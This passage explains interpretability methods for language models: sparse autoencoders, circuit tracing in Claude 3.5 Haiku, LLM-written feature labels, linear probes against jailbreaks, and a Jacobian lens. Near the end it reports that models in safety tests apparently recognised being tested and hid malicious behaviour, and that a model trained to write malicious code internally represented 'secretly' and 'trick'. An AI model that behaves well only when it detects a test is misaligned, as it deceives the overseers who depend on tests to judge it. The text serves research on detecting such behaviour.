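The rewriting works for any model whose prediction is a sum of coefficients times fixed features, provided the fitting procedure minimises squared errors plus a squared penalty. The features can be random, and there can be infinitely many. The random-feature model is a two-layer neural network in which only the second layer is fitted. If training also changed the first layer, the features would depend on the past returns, and the weights would no longer be fixed.

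Other common models lose some or all of this property. In a logistic regression with a squared penalty, the coefficients are still a mixture of the training cases' features, but the amount of each case in the mixture depends on the outcomes in a complicated way. The lasso uses the outcomes to select features, and boosted trees use them to set their splits. A single tree's prediction is still an average of the outcomes in a leaf, but different outcomes would have produced a different tree. Even in ridge regression, the weights depend on past returns if λ is chosen by how well it predicts them.

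Rewriting a model as weights on its training cases is not always useful, even when it is possible. A ridge regression on the readmission data would have 3,956 coefficients but 195,901 weights, one per patient. The method helps when training cases are few and mean something to the reader, as dated months do. Even in the stock market example, every forecast has its own 12 weights, so the backtest produces about 13,000, more than the number of features. Nagel could make sense of them because they followed a simple pattern over time, which he could summarise in two graphs and test with a rule of his own.

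## Language models and their millions of learned features

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Attribution methods can score the tokens of this prompt just as they score a loan applicant's features. Suppose the model gives "Austin" a probability of 80 per cent if the prompt contains both "capital" and "Dallas", and almost zero if either is missing. Each word then has a Shapley value of about 40 percentage points.

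These scores don't show how the model gets from the two words to the answer. It might identify the state as Texas and then find its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. Both routes fit the scores, but only the first would work for a town that no memorised sentence mentions. A reviewer also can't form expectations about single inputs, as the estate agent did. The fourth token may be "capital" in one prompt and a comma in the next, and its effect depends on the tokens around it. The reviewer therefore needs to check the logic in the model's internal activity.

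For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention layers copy information from one token's list to another's. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each list separately, using thousands of small units called neurons. Neurons are hard to interpret individually because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

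### A dictionary for internal activity

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites a token's list of numbers, *x*, as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₘdₘ*

Each *d* is a fixed list as long as *x*, and each *z* is the strength of that item, which is never negative and nearly always zero. The constant *b* is the same for every token. The dictionary items are the learned features. Ideally, each stands for something a person would recognise, such as legal language or misspelled words. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise the average over many tokens of

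‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *zⱼ*

where *x̂* is the sum above. The first part penalises inaccurate copies of *x* and the second penalises total strength, with λ setting the balance.

An example shows why this penalty favours using few items. Let *x* = (3, 4), with a dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using the first two items takes strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. Using only the third takes a strength of 5, so its penalty is lower. The squared penalty of the stock market model is lowest at strengths of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which use all three items and are harder to interpret.

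According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), such a dictionary usually has 16,384 to 262,144 learned features for a single layer of a model. Anthropic has used up to 30 million across all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This brings back the original difficulty. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study needed about 50 seconds to judge one feature's description, and at that rate judging 30 million descriptions would take more than 47 years without a break. Those 30 million features also form about 450 trillion pairs.

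Sparsity helps because only a few features are active at a time, an average of 235 per token in Haiku, so an analyst who wants to understand one answer can ignore nearly all of the dictionary. But examining single answers, like reading single patients' largest terms in the readmission model, misses faults that show up only in rare cases.

### The replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a model but not how one layer's activity produces the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic tried to trace the steps in between. They trained a transcoder, which reads the activity before an MLP layer and predicts what the layer will add. In their cross-layer version, a learned feature can contribute to the predictions for its own layer and all later ones. Training minimises

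Σ ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + λ Σ tanh(*c* × ‖*W*‖ × *a*)

The first sum runs over layers and compares each layer's true output *y* with the prediction *ŷ*. The second sum is a penalty that runs over features. Here *a* is a feature's strength, ‖*W*‖ is the overall size of its contributions, and λ and *c* are constants. The tanh function rises quickly, then levels off near 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features.

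Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model, a surrogate that has to imitate every layer and not only the final prediction. The largest one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Haiku was harder to imitate. Even with 30 million features, the reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the research model.

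An explanation based on a surrogate that picks a different word half the time would be unreliable. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activity.
2. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between the original's activity and the transcoder's prediction.
3. Fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between tokens, at the values they had in the original. Do the same for the numbers that rescale the activity.

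The local version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms would produce this match even if the transcoder's features were useless, so the match is not evidence of faithfulness.

The third step makes all direct effects between features linear. Each feature's input is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, each equal to the earlier feature's strength times a weight. An analyst can read these sums as a doctor reads an additive model, although they hold for only one prompt. Drawing every contribution as an arrow gives an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. No arrows lead into the error nodes, so a path traced backward from an output stops if it reaches one.

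Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the program prunes the graph. It first scales the arrows entering each node so that their absolute sizes add up to 1. It then multiplies the scaled sizes along each path from a node to the output and adds up the products to get that node's influence. If *A* is the matrix of scaled sizes, the sum over paths of every length is *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*. The program then drops the nodes with the least influence.

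Errors compound along these paths. If 80 per cent of the influence on the output comes from features, and 80 per cent of the influence on those features comes from tokens, only 64 per cent of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt. Pruning the graph leaves out more. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report the share of the input to the important nodes that each version of the graph accounts for.

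| Nodes kept | Input accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 (default) | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

The analyst then groups similar nodes by hand, because no automatic method worked well enough. The cross-layer design also makes graphs simpler: the average path is 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders in each layer. But on a prompt about Copenhagen, the cross-layer design collapsed a seven-step chain that the separate transcoders had found. If the original model works through such a chain, the simpler graph is less faithful.

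### From Dallas to Austin

The companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku and the Dallas prompt. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". The "Texas" features combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin". A direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" operates alongside this two-step route.

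To test the graph, the researchers changed the activity of these groups of features in the original model. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model produce words that weren't capitals. The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", as it should if its answer depends on an intermediate step that identifies the state.

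This is good evidence that the graph is faithful on its main point, and token scores could not have provided it. But some of the agreement is automatic, because the method holds part of the network fixed during an intervention, which forces certain effects on other features to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

A successful intervention can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which researchers edit a direction with two parts. One part tracks a concept but doesn't affect the output, while the other affects the output but is normally inactive. The edit passes a signal from the first part to the second and changes the answer, although the unedited model never uses that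 route. Suppressing "Texas" features is less open to this objection than adding "California" ones, because the "Texas" features are already active. But the researchers who suppressed them pushed them to negative values, which the features never have on their own.

Neither intervention shows that the model is sound, because the graph would be just as faithful if the model linked Texas to Houston and gave the wrong capital.

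The prompt "36+59=" also shows the difference between the two questions. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku uses parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit, which combine to give 95. Suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing those for a second number ending in 9 should then have given 92 (from 6 and 6), but the model answered 91. The graph therefore describes the paths better than it predicts the exact results of suppressing features. Anyone who only wants to know whether Haiku adds two-digit numbers correctly can run all 10,000 such sums and check the answers.

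### Prompts that the graphs don't explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own rough judgment, and they chose the published examples from the successes. When they looked for advance planning in poems, they found features for the planned rhyme in only about half.

More systematic tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew substantially over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable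 for single steps than for long chains.

Many failures come from the fixed attention patterns. For example, after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that attention selected that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label of the correct option but doesn't show how the model selected that option. Anthropic's researchers have since extended the method to trace why attention patterns form.

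Error terms cause other failures. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where such unusual prompts matter most.

By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain an invented answer, an analyst needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph doesn't show them. The asthma term would have been missing from a patient's list for a similar reason. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", but choosing such a comparison requires some idea of what to look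 for.

A larger dictionary doesn't always provide a single feature for each idea. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some contexts, and the features became narrower as the dictionary grew. One idea was split across several features, as with the five clotting-time terms in Münster.

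### Labels written by other language models

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. One model reads text excerpts in which a feature is active and describes what they have in common. Another uses the description to make predictions, which a program grades. Kim and colleagues used three scores, each from 0 to 1, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Score | What it tests |
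|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the description separates excerpts that activate the feature from random ones |
| Fuzz | Whether it separates correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones in the same kind of excerpt |
| Embedding | Whether its meaning is numerically closer to the activating excerpts than to random ones |

A high score is evidence that the label describes when the feature is active, but not that the feature affects the output or that the model is sound. The test of the label can also be too easy. A feature active only on algebra could score well with the label "mathematics", since few random excerpts contain any mathematics. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing labels on near misses instead, which here would be excerpts about geometry.

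People make such mistakes too. Ameisen and colleagues labelled one feature as standing for sums that end in 5. When they plotted its activity on all 10,000 two-digit sums, they saw that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. They could catch the error because they could test every case, which isn't possible for a feature related to refusals.

Because language models both write and score the labels, the models' errors can go unnoticed. Kim and colleagues' system, DECODE, has people review the labels. It combines descriptions from three language models and sorts problems by their source. A description may miss a pattern that the excerpts share, or the feature may have no clear pattern to describe. Two features may also divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state",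 which had a feature of its own. Each label looked fine alone, and an expert noticed the problem only by reading the two side by side.

Three experts each spent about two hours with the system on the 16,384 features of one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9b. They judged a small selection by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. By this count, 45 to 51 per cent of features had good explanations, and 43 to 46 per cent had no coherent pattern.

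These shares are uncertain because the classifier assigned over 99 per cent of the final categories. To check quality, one of the researchers judged 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. The table gives agreement as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect, averaged over the categories.

| Source of the categories | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Automatic thresholds alone | 0.36 |
| One expert with the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
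| The expert's own judgments only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| The classifier's extensions only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The combined score isn't evidence for the classifier, because at least one person judged each of the 233 features. The sample was probably harder than average, because the system had steered the experts towards ambiguous cases. The reference judgments are also open to question, because the researcher read reasons written by Claude Opus 4.8 before judging.

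Kim and colleagues make a narrower claim that has better support. All three experts found that most failures came from features without a clear pattern, and the automatic thresholds classed 58 per cent of such features as well explained. Rewriting the labels of these features wouldn't help, because they have little pattern to describe.

### Random features and simple probes

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. They created artificial activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of sparse autoencoder they tested reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the activity. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Reproducing the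 activity accurately is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own concepts.

They then used real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with three kinds of altered versions. In the first, the dictionary stayed at random values. In the second, the part that decides when features are active stayed at random values. In the third, the dictionary could move only a little from a random start.

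| Measure | Restricted version | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Score of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The results are less damning for sparse autoencoders than the word "random" suggests. In the version where the random directions could move a little, each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction unrelated to that start. Two random directions in the smaller of the two language models would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these features could learn a good deal. The experiment shows that the scores aren't enough to validate a dictionary, but it doesn't show that trained dictionaries are worthless. In a related finding,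 Lamsiyah and colleagues report that some label scores were similar for trained language models and models with random weights.

A second comparison is with linear probes, which are linear models that predict a chosen property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the raw numbers inside a language model. In a comparison published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained detectors of harmful intent on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others that included new kinds of jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards).

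The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on one learned feature couldn't fit its own training data. Detectors using about 20 features did well on familiar cases but clearly worse on the new ones. Retraining the sparse autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's copy of the activity, which suggests the copy had lost relevant information.

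In a model the size of Gemma-2-9b, the winning probe has 3,584 coefficients, too many to check by reading, so the evidence for it comes from a held-out test. That test shows that the language model's activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it, so it doesn't establish that the probe faithfully explains the model. It also doesn't show that the model responds soundly to harmful requests.

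Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, partly because of this experiment. Other teams had also reported poor results when they used learned features to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour, and the method had few successes against strong alternatives. Smith and colleagues concluded that it was unlikely to transform the field but could still help with puzzling failures. In their own project, it had revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a probe could have used those differences to tell them apart.

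Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could reveal such accidental patterns about as well as sparse autoencoders. They also found that combining sparse autoencoders with other methods brought no consistent gain over the other methods alone. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall that early gains kept disappearing once they found a strong alternative. Two of them also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent.

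Peng, Movva and colleagues reply in *Position* that the negative results concern known concepts, whereas sparse autoencoders are especially good at discovering unknown ones. The distinction is reasonable because a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so it can't help a reviewer who doesn't know what fault to expect. People judging image models in the experiments on spurious signals had this problem. But Kantamneni and colleagues' result on accidental patterns counts against the reply. The best test would give auditors models with faults they hadn't been told about and compare learned features with simpler search methods.

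### Reading words from internal activity

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that avoids the labelling problem. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary instead of a learned dictionary. It starts from the average effect of small changes in a layer's activity:

*J* = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_layer]

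Here *h*_layer is a token's list of numbers at the chosen layer, and *h*_final is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts. The researchers get the directions by multiplying *J* by the table the model uses to turn its final activity into token scores. Activity along the "Texas" direction, for instance, tends to make the model more likely to produce "Texas", now or later. To read a layer, the researchers list the tokens with the highest scores.

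While Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed an instruction to count to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. According to Anthropic's summary, models that couldn't use this part of their activity still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost more complex abilities. This is evidence that the words reflect something the model uses, not only something an observer can predict from its activity.

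The most important result for validation comes from safety tests, where words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared and removing the corresponding activity could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. If a model behaves well partly because it has recognised a test, the test is poor evidence that the model is sound in use. Outcome tests were a more reliable fallback in earlier cases, since a pneumonia model can't recognise that someone is testing it. However, removing activity also alters the model, so some of the bad behaviour could be a side effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing such edits with others of the same size, which would help to distinguish side effects from behaviour that was already there.

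The lens can't rule out harmful plans in a model. It covers only concepts that fit into a single token, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the part it describes. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Finding no such words in another model would be much weaker evidence that the model is harmless, because a harmful plan might not take a form the lens can read.

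### Tools in use in late 2026

Researchers haven't settled on one method. Sparse autoencoders remain in wide use, as Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey shows. DeepMind has changed its priorities but has continued to release interpretability tools. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites the technical paper for one of them, Gemma Scope 2, the successor to DeepMind's earlier collection of sparse autoencoders. Linear probes are the stronger choice when labelled examples of the property to detect are available.

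People outside Anthropic can also use circuit tracing. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library, with graphs that anyone can explore on the website Neuronpedia. The site also offers Jacobian lens readings for open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests of the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. All these tools need access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use them on commercial models with secret weights and have to rely on what the developers publish.
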